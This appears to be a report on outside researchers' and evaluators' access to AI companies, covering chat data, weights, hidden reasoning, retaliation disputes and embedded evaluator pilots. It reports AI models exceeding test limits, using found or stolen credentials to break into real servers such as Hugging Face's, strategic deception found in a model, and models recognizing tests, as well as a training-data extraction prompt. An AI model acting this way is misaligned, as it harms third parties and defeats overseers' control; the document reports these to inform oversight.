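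Researchers who can't get raw logs have three main alternatives. They can use what the company publishes about its own users, such as Anthropic's Economic Index. They can ask people to donate their chats. Or they can use a public collection such as WildChat, which contains about a million ChatGPT conversations from people who agreed to have their chats collected in return for free use of the model.

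| Source | Whose conversations it covers | What a psychologist would miss | Who can check the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own study | Potentially all users | Anything the company chose not to ask or publish | Usually only the company |
| Donated chats | People who agree to take part | People too embarrassed to donate, and the company's own records about the donors | The research team, and others if the donors agree |
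| Public dataset | Users of whichever service collected it | Most teenagers' ordinary use, and what happened to them later | Anyone who downloads it |

The best data for the psychologist is therefore the hardest for outsiders to check. A company could compare millions of teenagers before and after a change to the chatbot, but it would choose which comparison to make. If teenagers donated their chats, she could interview them as well, though those who had the worst experiences might be the least willing to share them.

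A company has a strong privacy case for refusing to give researchers raw chat logs. Its case is much weaker if a researcher sends it her analysis code and asks only for the totals, since companies already analyze chats this way for their own reports. The conversations could stay on the company's servers, though staff would have to check that the code didn't leak anything, and totals for small groups would still need random noise added to protect individuals.

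The company could also ask users for permission. The training data for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 included chats from users who had opted in, according to Anthropic documentation quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*. A company that can ask users to let it train on their conversations can also ask them to let outsiders study those conversations. Teenagers would need extra protection, and probably their parents' consent. A developer that used chats freely for its own purposes but cited privacy when researchers asked for them would be applying its privacy standard inconsistently.

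### Model weights and dangerous abilities

Someone who stole a closed model's weights could run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, and could fine-tune it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The developer could not cut off the thief's access or recall the copy, and it would have lost an expensive asset. A privacy breach at a social media company can also do permanent harm, but it does not give the thief a new tool of this kind.

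A stolen model is most dangerous when it can do something harmful that no open-weight model can. Once an open-weight model has the same ability, a criminal gains much less by stealing the older model, so a reason for secrecy that was sound at release may be weak two years later.

Published findings can also be dangerous. If a tester finds that a model helps with one difficult step in making a weapon, a malicious reader might learn from a full report which model to use and what to ask it. The tester can often publish the conclusion without the step. Government testers may be able to check the details, and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says governments have particular expertise in national security.

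Outside testing can also cause security problems. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed two incidents in which its models had reached the public internet during outside tests of their hacking ability and gone beyond the intended limits.

The UK AI Security Institute ran the first test. It deliberately gave the models internet access so that they could work more like real attackers. It also turned off the filters that normally restrict hacking. The models were allowed to attack only a simulated network, but nobody had told them exactly how they could use the open internet. The institute identified 19 events in which models went too far. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another company's models. GPT-5.6 Sol used real outside accounts and services, and it exposed a server containing attack code to the internet. The setup did not work, and there is no evidence that any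 real system contacted the server.

The test began on July 25. On July 28 the institute's monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. They told OpenAI on August 3.

Irregular ran the second test, in which the models were supposed to have no internet access and had been told so. The test environment was misconfigured, and the fictional target happened to share its name with a real website. A model broke into the real site and used login details it found, apparently treating the site as part of the exercise. When OpenAI published its account, Irregular had found no effects beyond the site's own data, but its audit was unfinished.

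Both testers stopped the affected tests. The institute isolated the machines involved, while Irregular added safeguards and notified the people affected. OpenAI promised that in the following weeks it would review how it approves internet access and reduced safeguards for outside tests. The review would also cover isolation, monitoring, the handling of login details, when to stop a test, and how quickly testers report incidents.

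These mistakes by a government institute and a specialist firm give developers good reason to be careful about who tests a model with its safeguards lowered. OpenAI said it wanted to preserve rigorous independent evaluation, and it proposed better controls rather than using the incidents as a reason to end outside testing. Narrower safeguards like these make a security reason believable. The incidents have little bearing on our psychologist, who wants to send a teenager's messages to a public model with every safeguard on.

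### Hidden reasoning and training details

A company's motive for hiding its models' raw reasoning is much harder to judge, because several motives would lead to the same decision. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it said it had decided to hide the raw reasoning after weighing the user's experience, its competitive advantage and its ability to monitor the model.

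Developers may withhold a model's raw reasoning to keep it useful for monitoring. It is useful evidence partly because the developer has not trained it to look acceptable. If every user could read it, the developer would be under pressure to do so, and the model might learn to leave out the parts that matter most for monitoring. Raw reasoning can also contain dangerous details that the model omits from its answer.

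The competitive argument for withholding a model's reasoning is that rivals could train their own models on it. The reasoning shows how the model works through hard problems, so rivals could gain some of the same ability without the expense of developing it themselves.

OpenAI also said it did not want to show users reasoning that it had not trained to follow its policies. This is a reasonable concern about the product, but the same text could also embarrass the company. For example, a chatbot's reasoning might note that the user is probably fourteen before the chatbot gives her advice meant for adults. A journalist or her family's lawyer would want to see that reasoning.

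These arguments are better reasons to hide the text from the public than from all outsiders. OpenAI already lets METR and Apollo Research read it. A psychologist who signed a confidentiality agreement and read a few hundred samples would put little pressure on OpenAI to clean up the text, and she would not give a rival enough material to train a model. If OpenAI still refused her access, it would need another reason, such as the cost of vetting her.

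Disclosing training details raises similar problems. The passage that Stanford CRFM quotes lists broad categories of training data, such as public web pages, third-party material and paid contractors' work. A more exact list might help competitors, but it might also help copyright owners decide whom to sue.

Trade secret law does little to separate a company's wish to protect valuable information from its wish to avoid embarrassment. As Morten and colleagues explain, information can count as a trade secret in the United States if it has economic value, competitors don't generally know it and can't easily find it out, and the company takes reasonable care to guard it. An embarrassing decision about training could meet all of these conditions. In 2021 Facebook told senators that its internal research on young people's mental health was proprietary, and that it kept the research confidential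 to encourage frank discussion among staff. That may have been true, but the research was also very bad publicity for the company.

Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, including details about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Instead, it gives outside evaluators deep access and has them publish their evidence and conclusions.

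A few weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed how much this can leave out. METR had examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its rivals move faster.

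The reason for the redactions is plausible, since a report on what makes AI research faster could well help a competitor speed up its own. Anthropic also let METR disclose that redactions had occurred and list important evidence that it could not discuss, so readers at least know that something is missing. But METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers who might have interpreted it differently cannot examine it.

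An evaluator can check a company's conclusions without checking its reasons for secrecy. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and described the redactions in the public version. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers a different Anthropic report. METR notes that this report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and says it did not review whether Anthropic was right to withhold that evidence.

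Some critics, including SE Gyges (2026) in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubt that METR is independent enough to judge. Gyges points to social ties between the two organizations' staff, which METR discloses, and to Anthropic's power to end the arrangement. METR has still seen evidence that its critics have not, but the ties are a reason to want a second evaluator with the same access.

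### Better reasons and harder cases

AI developers have their strongest case for refusing to share weights or models with reduced safeguards, because giving the wrong person access could cause serious harm and be impossible to undo. This is a better reason than Facebook had for suspending the NYU team. Developers also have a stronger privacy case for withholding raw chat logs than platforms had for withholding public posts. Their case is weaker for raw reasoning and training details, where a confidentiality agreement would often be enough, and weakest for ordinary queries, which the public can already make.

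A pretext is harder to detect when a company has better reasons to refuse access. Outsiders suspected Facebook because its explanation did not match the FTC order or the extension's code. A developer that withholds training details to avoid embarrassment can give a true security or commercial reason, which will pass the same kind of check.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 40 of every 100 refusals by platforms are pretexts, and that outsiders can expose 70 percent of these because the stated reasons are poor. That leaves 12 undetected. Now suppose that AI developers are more honest and only 20 of their 100 refusals are pretexts, but the stated reasons are so good that outsiders can expose only 10 percent. That leaves 18 undetected, more than for the platforms, even though the developers use half as many pretexts.

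Outsiders can improve their chances by proposing a safeguard that removes the stated problem. If a developer tells our psychologist that it cannot share teenagers' chats because of privacy, she can offer to let its staff run her analysis and release only totals for large groups. If it says checking her code would cost too much, she can offer to pay. The developer might still have a good reason to refuse, but it would have to be different from the one it first gave.

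## Cases of withdrawn access and penalized critics

A company's rules and stated reasons are limited evidence of how it treats critics. The other evidence comes from a few disputes that became public, most with conflicting accounts. These disputes are hard to interpret because people who investigate a company often break one of its rules and publish something unwelcome at about the same time. A penalty that follows could be retaliation, or the company could be enforcing the rule as it would against anyone.

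Timing alone can't show whether a company penalized a critic for the criticism or for breaking a rule. It is more informative when the penalty fits the criticism better than it fits the broken rule. One social media case has evidence of this kind, so it is a useful standard for the AI cases.

### X and the Center for Countering Digital Hate

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) is a nonprofit that studies and campaigns against hate and false information online. After Elon Musk bought Twitter, CCDH published reports on hateful posts that the company had left up. In July 2023 the company, by then called X, sued CCDH. Its stated complaint was that CCDH had scraped posts, which X's terms forbade, and had used another organization's login to a commercial tool for analyzing tweets.

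X did not sue for defamation, which would have required it to show that the reports were false. Yet it sought tens of millions of dollars for the advertising it lost after CCDH published them. Copying some public posts could hardly have cost X that much. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case on March 25, 2024 (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Order (granting CCDH's Motion to Dismiss)*, 2024). He thought X's own complaint made it unmistakable that the company wanted to punish CCDH for its criticism, and perhaps to discourage other critics.

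The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's X Corp's Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers* describes the brief that the institute and three civil liberties groups filed in the case. They argued that companies should not be able to use contract claims to punish criticism or collect damages for reputational harm alone.

X appealed the ruling, and the Ninth Circuit heard the appeal around the end of September 2026. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that one judge questioned X's claim for damages and another doubted that anyone could be liable for publishing true information. X seems more likely to lose than win, though judges sometimes ask hard questions of the side they end up favoring.

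CCDH still had to defend itself for more than three years, and winning in one court doesn't always end the matter. X also sued Media Matters, a left-leaning watchdog, over an article about the platform, and one of those suits is in Ireland. A California judge ordered X to stop pursuing the Irish suit, but an appeals court lifted the order in December 2025 because Media Matters had waited too long to ask for it (Varona, 2025, *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules*).

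### Midjourney and Reid Southen

In late 2023, Reid Southen, a film concept artist, began posting pictures from the image generator Midjourney that closely matched frames from well-known movies. He and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus described the results in IEEE Spectrum in January 2024. Some of their prompts didn't name a film or character. For example, they got the Simpsons when they asked for a popular 1990s cartoon with yellow skin.

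According to the article, Midjourney banned Southen after he reported his first results and kept his subscription fee. He opened another account, posted more pictures, and lost that account too. He needed two more accounts to finish the project, and Midjourney banned both. Shortly before Christmas, the company added a rule against using the service to try to violate copyright. Users who broke it could face a permanent ban or legal action.

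Southen and Marcus report no explanation from Midjourney for the bans, so the new rule is the closest thing to a stated reason. The rule fits Southen's case poorly, because he was showing that the product copied films, not trying to sell copies. Midjourney also seems to have tolerated such images when nobody was complaining. Disney and Universal alleged in a June 2025 lawsuit that the company displayed images of their characters on its own website.

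The later bans have an ordinary explanation, since most online services remove people who open new accounts to get around a ban. The first ban looks like retaliation, although without Midjourney's records we can't rule out that software flagged his prompts. Midjourney is also a small company that mainly makes pictures, so its behavior is weak evidence of how OpenAI or Google would behave. The bans did not keep the findings secret, and the film studios later made a similar case in court.

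### OpenAI's warnings about hidden reasoning

In September 2024, days after releasing o1 with its raw reasoning hidden, OpenAI emailed warnings to some users who had tried to get the model to reveal that reasoning. Ars Technica reported that OpenAI accused them of trying to get around safeguards and threatened to cut off their access to the model. Marco Figueroa, who ran an AI bug bounty program at Mozilla, received a warning and complained that it hindered his safety research. The prompt engineer Riley Goodside received one after using the phrase "reasoning trace".

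OpenAI had published its reasons for hiding the text, including competition and its own ability to monitor the model. The warnings enforced that decision, and they apparently went to curious customers as well as researchers. Nobody had yet published anything damaging for the company to punish. An automated filter triggered by certain words would explain the pattern better than retaliation.

Ars Technica described threats of bans, not completed bans, so the direct harm was small. The warnings probably still affected research, because a researcher who depends on her account for other work has a good reason to drop a study after one such email, whether a person or an automated system sent it. OpenAI has kept the restriction and has since made it explicit in its usage policies.

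### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits

In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, to at least seven nonprofits that had criticized its plans to become a more conventional for-profit company, according to NBC News. To send them, it used a lawsuit that Elon Musk, who had helped found OpenAI, had brought to stop the change.

One was Encode, a small group that worked on California's AI safety bill, SB 53. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, wrote in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home one evening in August with a subpoena for his private messages about the bill, among other things. Calvin accused OpenAI of using Musk's suit as a pretext to intimidate critics while the legislature was considering SB 53.

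Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that subpoenas were a normal part of litigation. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block OpenAI's restructuring, and OpenAI wanted to know who was paying for such efforts. A company can fairly ask that about a group that supports its opponent in court.

That explanation is less convincing for the Midas Project, a watchdog group run by Tyler Johnston. The group had not filed a brief for Musk and had also criticized his AI company. Johnston said that OpenAI wanted a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the restructuring. A list of donors would have been enough to reveal any funding from Musk. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that the episode did not seem great.

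Of the AI cases, this one most resembles X's suit, because OpenAI's demands went well beyond their stated purpose. But X asked for enough money to ruin CCDH, while OpenAI asked for documents, and lawyers routinely ask for more documents than they need. No judge ruled that OpenAI was punishing speech. According to Calvin, Encode objected to the demands and OpenAI did not go to court to enforce them. SB 53 became law anyway. The demands still burdened groups with few staff, and Johnston said that insurers had turned the Midas Project down because of the dispute.

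The targets were also campaigners, and none of them lost access to a model. The subpoenas are weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat an academic who published an unflattering test result.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The company brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later OpenAI fired three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

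*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation and that Balesni had also worked on it. Wang was a program manager on the safety team. The Wall Street Journal broke the news of the firings on October 1. According to *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), the Journal described the dispute as being about confidential information that the three had allegedly shared with an outside AI safety organization.

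The three published a four-page letter on October 8, addressed to OpenAI's safety committees and an advisory council. They denied mishandling information, including in a suspected leak to The Information about how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra model. They wrote that the abrupt firings had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. They also feared that OpenAI might use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

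Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave different accounts of why OpenAI fired them. Korbak said the company told him verbally, not in writing, that it was over how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company objected to her opening an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her access to it for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove that access when she no longer needed it. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and the letter describes him as careful to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He thought OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

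OpenAI responded the next day that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. It did not list the violations or connect the firings to METR or Hugging Face.

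Korbak's account, if accurate, is the strongest evidence of retaliation, because it makes his contact with an evaluator central to the decision. But "the way I communicated with METR" could mean that he told METR awkward truths or that he sent it files without permission. Since OpenAI gave him nothing in writing, outsiders can't check which it was. The differences between the three accounts don't help much either, because an honest investigation might find that three people had broken different rules, and so might a manager looking for grounds to remove them. OpenAI's silence about details looks evasive, although employers often avoid publishing accusations against former staff.

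Employees also owe a company more than outsiders do, because they promise to protect its secrets and see many of them. OpenAI could therefore have had good grounds to fire someone for conduct that would be harmless in a university researcher. The case doesn't show that OpenAI would penalize our psychologist for testing a chatbot, or even that it would penalize METR. OpenAI hasn't visibly penalized METR so far, since METR published another critical report on the company later that month.

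The case does show a weakness in deep access. An evaluator needs employees to find documents, explain logs and point out questions that nobody thought to ask. If those employees believe that sending one message too many could get them fired, they will send fewer. The evaluator would then learn less, even though its contract with the company had not changed. This could happen even if OpenAI had good reasons to fire all three, as long as their colleagues doubt that it did.

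### Anthropic cuts off a competitor

Companies can also withdraw access without penalizing a critic. In August 2025, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's API access to Claude. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude's coding tools in violation of its terms, which forbade customers from using the service to build competing products. OpenAI replied that it was normal to test other companies' models and called the decision disappointing.

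Anthropic's motive for restricting OpenAI's access was openly commercial. It also said it would keep giving OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. This was more selective than Twitter's withdrawal in 2023, when the company raised prices for sociologists as well as spammers and marketers. It shows that an AI developer can shut down one use of its API and still allow safety testing. However, OpenAI is a large company that can offer its own models in return, and a lone academic might not get the same exception.

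### The UK AI Security Institute

The most serious interruption of an outside evaluator's access so far began in September 2026. The UK AI Security Institute had tested leading models before release since 2023, with developers cooperating voluntarily. Early that month, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute first. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) states that this had never happened with an Anthropic model. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the decision caused concern in the institute and elsewhere in the British government.

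Two weeks later, it emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Until then, this had looked like another case of a company withdrawing voluntary access once it became inconvenient. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) summarizes Politico's reporting, which traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

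The stated reason was that US officials wanted to make sure American systems were safe before partners got the models. One official told Politico that the companies were American and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". That is hard to reconcile with the institute's record of testing Anthropic's earlier models before release, unless the policy was new or the US had finished its checks sooner for those models. The institute had also let some models go too far in a hacking test that July, which might have worried US officials, but none of these reports connects the test to the request.

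Facebook had cited a regulator's order that did not require it to suspend the New York University researchers. Anthropic had a better excuse, because the government had in fact asked. It is less clear whether Anthropic could have refused. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute over an earlier US government role in approving who could use advanced models, which the White House, but not CNBC's sources, described as voluntary. The government had also blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals earlier in the year, so the company would probably treat a request as close to an order.

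The interruption affected more than one launch. The models that the White House reportedly wanted to check first were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which all launched on September 22 (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the US had reversed its decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reports that developers could again give the institute early access without trouble from the administration. Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) credits private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, for the reversal and reports that the restored access also covered unreleased models from Google DeepMind.

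The British government confirmed the next day that testing before release would continue. Narayan was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest models, but he would not promise that the arrangement would last. He said that a country that depends on another's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as quoted in The Next Web's *UK says it will again test OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026).

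The AI Security Institute seems to have regained substantial access. On December 1 it published results for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, which ordinary customers cannot do. It does not state whether the tests took place before release, so it is good evidence of deep access but not of early access.

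The interruption lasted about five weeks, counting from the first reports about Mythos 5.1. That is short compared with the years researchers have waited for platform data, but missed pre-release testing cannot be made up after a model is released. The loss was greater for Mythos 5.1 because Anthropic had made it available only to a set of US organizations, so the institute could not query it as a customer either.

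The lessons from social media did not cover this situation, because they concerned companies that changed their minds about access and laws that might force them to provide it. Here, one government blocked access and another persuaded it to reverse the decision. A university team would not have had a minister to lobby for it. An evaluator of advanced models may now need permission from both the developer and the developer's government, and either can refuse.

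### Findings that did not end access

Some researchers have published embarrassing findings about AI models and kept their access. In 2023 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, found that ChatGPT sometimes output its training data when asked to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. For about $200 they extracted more than 10,000 passages, some of which contained people's contact details. They reported the problem to OpenAI in August, waited 90 days, and published in November. Nothing suggests that OpenAI penalized them.

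A few days later, 404 Media reported that ChatGPT had begun warning people who tried the same prompt that they might be violating its terms. OpenAI had tolerated the researchers but made their experiment harder to repeat. This may have been a sensible way to protect the people whose details were in the data, but it also kept others from checking whether the problem had gone away.

Apollo Research found strategic deception in an early version of Claude Opus 4, a result at least as unflattering. Anthropic included the finding in its safety report on the model, and a few months later Apollo was testing Claude Sonnet 4.5. After outsiders discovered emergent misalignment using OpenAI's fine-tuning service, OpenAI studied it further. The company later phased out the service, but for all customers and more than a year after the discovery.

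These cases suggest that AI developers do not punish every unwelcome result. But these results were easier to accept, because the researchers had found faults that the companies wanted to understand, and Apollo worked with the developer before publication. The researchers were not asking advertisers to leave or legislators to pass a bill. CCDH and the nonprofits that OpenAI subpoenaed were trying to change what a company did, and their success could reduce its revenue or limit its freedom.

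A psychologist who found that teenagers grew more attached to a chatbot after an update might fall between the two groups. Her result would be scientific, but newspapers and lawyers would soon use it. We don't have a good AI case of this kind on either side.

### What goes unreported

Public disputes are a poor sample of what happens to researchers. They leave out researchers who publish critical papers and keep their access, which makes companies look harsher than they are. They also leave out doctoral students who give up a study because a supervisor thinks the terms forbid it, which makes companies look more tolerant than they are.

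Press reports of penalties against AI researchers don't show how common penalties are or how many researchers were deterred. Suppose five researchers are penalized in a year for testing models in ways the companies dislike, and newspapers report all five cases. If 2,000 researchers did such testing, the rate of punishment is 0.25 percent. If only 50 did, it is 10 percent. The newspapers would report the same five cases either way, even if another 400 researchers had dropped their plans out of fear.

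Publicity also depends on who the target is. Southen had striking pictures to post, and Calvin had a story about a deputy at his door. An evaluator given a narrower contract would have less to show and might have signed an agreement not to discuss the terms. Deep access therefore probably produces fewer public complaints than API access, regardless of how companies behave.

### How strong the evidence is

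The four AI disputes over penalties all have ordinary explanations. The evidence that would settle each of them is mostly in the company's hands.

| Case | Ordinary explanation | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Midjourney's bans | Southen broke a copyright rule, then opened new accounts to get around a ban | How often Midjourney banned users who made similar pictures and did not post about them |
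| Hidden-reasoning warnings | A filter reacted to certain words | Whether researchers got more warnings than other users who wrote the same things |
| OpenAI's subpoenas | Lawyers were looking for Musk's money | How OpenAI chose the recipients, and whether it considered asking only about funding |
| OpenAI's dismissals | Employees broke rules on sensitive information | The findings of the investigation, and what happened to other employees who broke the same rules |

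There is good evidence that social media companies have retaliated, because in X's case a judge could infer the motive from the company's own complaint. The evidence that AI developers have done so is suggestive. It is strongest for Midjourney's first ban and the subpoena to the Midas Project, weaker for the dismissals, and very weak for the hidden-reasoning warnings. None of these four cases shows a frontier developer penalizing an outside researcher for publishing model test results.

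The evidence that access gets revoked is stronger, since nobody disputes that Anthropic cut off OpenAI or that the UK institute did not have access to Mythos 5.1. These cases show that access to AI models can be revoked in practice as well as on paper, but not that developers revoke it to silence critics, because one withdrawal was aimed at a competitor and the other came at a government's request.

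The psychologist is therefore less likely to face retaliation than an automated suspension that nobody corrects. She should keep a second account with another provider, save her transcripts, and have her university's lawyers read the terms before she starts. An employee who told her what the company already knew would take a much larger risk.

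## Pilots that place outside evaluators inside AI companies

Most outsiders who study AI companies do so from a distance, but embedded evaluators work inside them. Several frontier developers promised in September 2026 to let embedded evaluators in, and Anthropic and OpenAI now give a few evaluators access. The closest precedent in social media is a study that Facebook ran with academics in 2020.

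### The 2020 Facebook and Instagram election study

Facebook and 17 outside academics studied how Facebook and Instagram affected Americans' politics during the 2020 presidential election. Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic team. The researchers recruited consenting users, changed what some of them saw for about three months, and left other participants' feeds alone for comparison. They then surveyed participants to measure whether the groups' political attitudes had diverged.

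Outsiders could not have altered so many feeds without the company's help. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the experiments, which had more than 20,000 participants on each platform. Some of them saw the newest posts first instead of in the order chosen by the ranking software. They spent less time on the platforms and saw more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. Our psychologist would like to run this kind of experiment on teenagers' feeds.

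Facebook, which became Meta in 2021, paid the costs, and the academics took no money from the company. They registered their plans in advance, and the lead academic authors had the final say over the papers' content. Meta could object on privacy or legal grounds but not because it disliked a result. However, only Meta's employees could handle the raw data, so the academics specified the analyses and company staff ran them. The first papers appeared in July 2023, about two years after the earliest date the company had given.

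The project's independent observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, published his assessment, *Independence by Permission* (2023), in Science alongside the first papers. He judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but advised against using the project as a model, because the academics' independence depended on Meta's permission. They relied on Meta's staff, who knew what data the company held and how its systems worked, even to learn what they could ask for.

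Bagchi and colleagues (2024) challenged the feed experiment in Science, pointing out that while it was running, Meta had made 63 emergency changes to its news feed around the election to limit false claims about voting. They estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of the news users viewed fell by at least 24 percent. The comparison group therefore saw less news from these sources than usual, so the experiment may reveal little about Facebook's usual ranking software.

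Guess and colleagues stood by their results, and nobody has shown that Meta made the changes to influence the study. But Meta had already cited the first papers as evidence that its platforms do not by themselves polarize people. Meta's control over the data and the system that the academics were studying caused the trouble, while its money seems to have done no harm.

### The Hugging Face incident and the September pledges

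AI developers had given outsiders some inside access before anyone promised embedded evaluators. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies let the nonprofit test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. They also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote each company a private report, then wrote a public report after the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as partners in pilot risk assessments.

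Placing outside evaluators inside AI companies was still unusual in July 2026, when OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers. Outside evaluators had mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

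Apollo also gives more general reasons for testing earlier and inside the company. Some of the worst risks arise when a company uses a model internally, for example if the model tries to corrupt its successor. Many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model, and some models recognize when they are being tested. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published this, so it had an interest in the conclusion. But its point about monitoring is hard to dispute, because outsiders can't learn whether a company's monitors cover all its agents by questioning a finished chatbot.

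In September, leaders of frontier AI companies called for slowing the development of the most advanced AI, with embedded evaluators as the first step. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recounts that the companies committed to giving outsiders employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. Anthropic pledged this first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed on September 12, and Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also called for embedding outsiders. There was also support inside the companies. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter by three dismissed OpenAI researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, mentions a petition called Pacing the Frontier that 394 OpenAI employees signed.

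The earlier formula, in which a company grants access when its gain V exceeds its expected losses and costs, helps explain the timing. The Hugging Face incident raised V because senators took testimony about it that same month, and a company could answer them better if it could point to independent inspectors. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI argues against government-led oversight partly by claiming that the industry can keep itself safe by hosting such organizations. V could fall again when public attention fades.

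OpenAI also made commitments under an agreement called the White House Accord, and in November it presented its embedded evaluators as fulfilling them. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds that plausible. But he notes that the company did not mention Altman's much stronger pledge, and he suspects that it is retreating from that pledge to the Accord commitments.

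### The conditions evaluators asked for

"Employee-like" is ambiguous because employees have different levels of access. A senior safety researcher can read many training records that a new employee in the finance department cannot. Six days after Altman's pledge, more than 100 researchers and heads of organizations tried to define the term by setting five conditions in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and Mitch Prinstein, who co-directs a center on technology and brain development.

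1. Evaluators should be independent and keep full editorial control. Developers should not own or govern them or have other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on the findings.
2. Developers should bring in several organizations with different expertise, and let them explain where they disagree with each other and with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms, and to speak to the company's board without a filter. The company may redact only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security, through a process with a time limit.
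4. Companies should not retaliate over unflattering conclusions, whether through lawsuits or by leaving an evaluator without funds.
5. Evaluators should see what senior employees doing comparable risk assessments see, apart from sensitive customer data, and should be able to speak candidly with relevant staff one on one.

Several signatories run or work for organizations, such as Transluce and METR, that a developer might invite in, so they had reason to ask for a lot. But the fifth condition requires only that an outsider checking a risk assessment have the same evidence as the people who wrote it.

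In its own principles, published at the end of September, Apollo warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions. No access clause can solve this problem, because a company could give evaluators everything they asked for, let them publish the full report, and still carry on as before.

### The first agreements

Anthropic started with METR, whose assessment describes how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in October 2026. METR could read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and extensive other non-public data. OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organizations.

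Apollo Research is investigating whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether anyone would notice. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months. The team plans to test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that tough tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo intends to publish two reports.

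METR's first assignment at OpenAI is to look for misaligned behavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can query checkpoints from the run, read records of what the models did in training, and set its own priorities within the run. It had already separately tested OpenAI's internal monitoring of its AI agents and published a report on the weaknesses it found.

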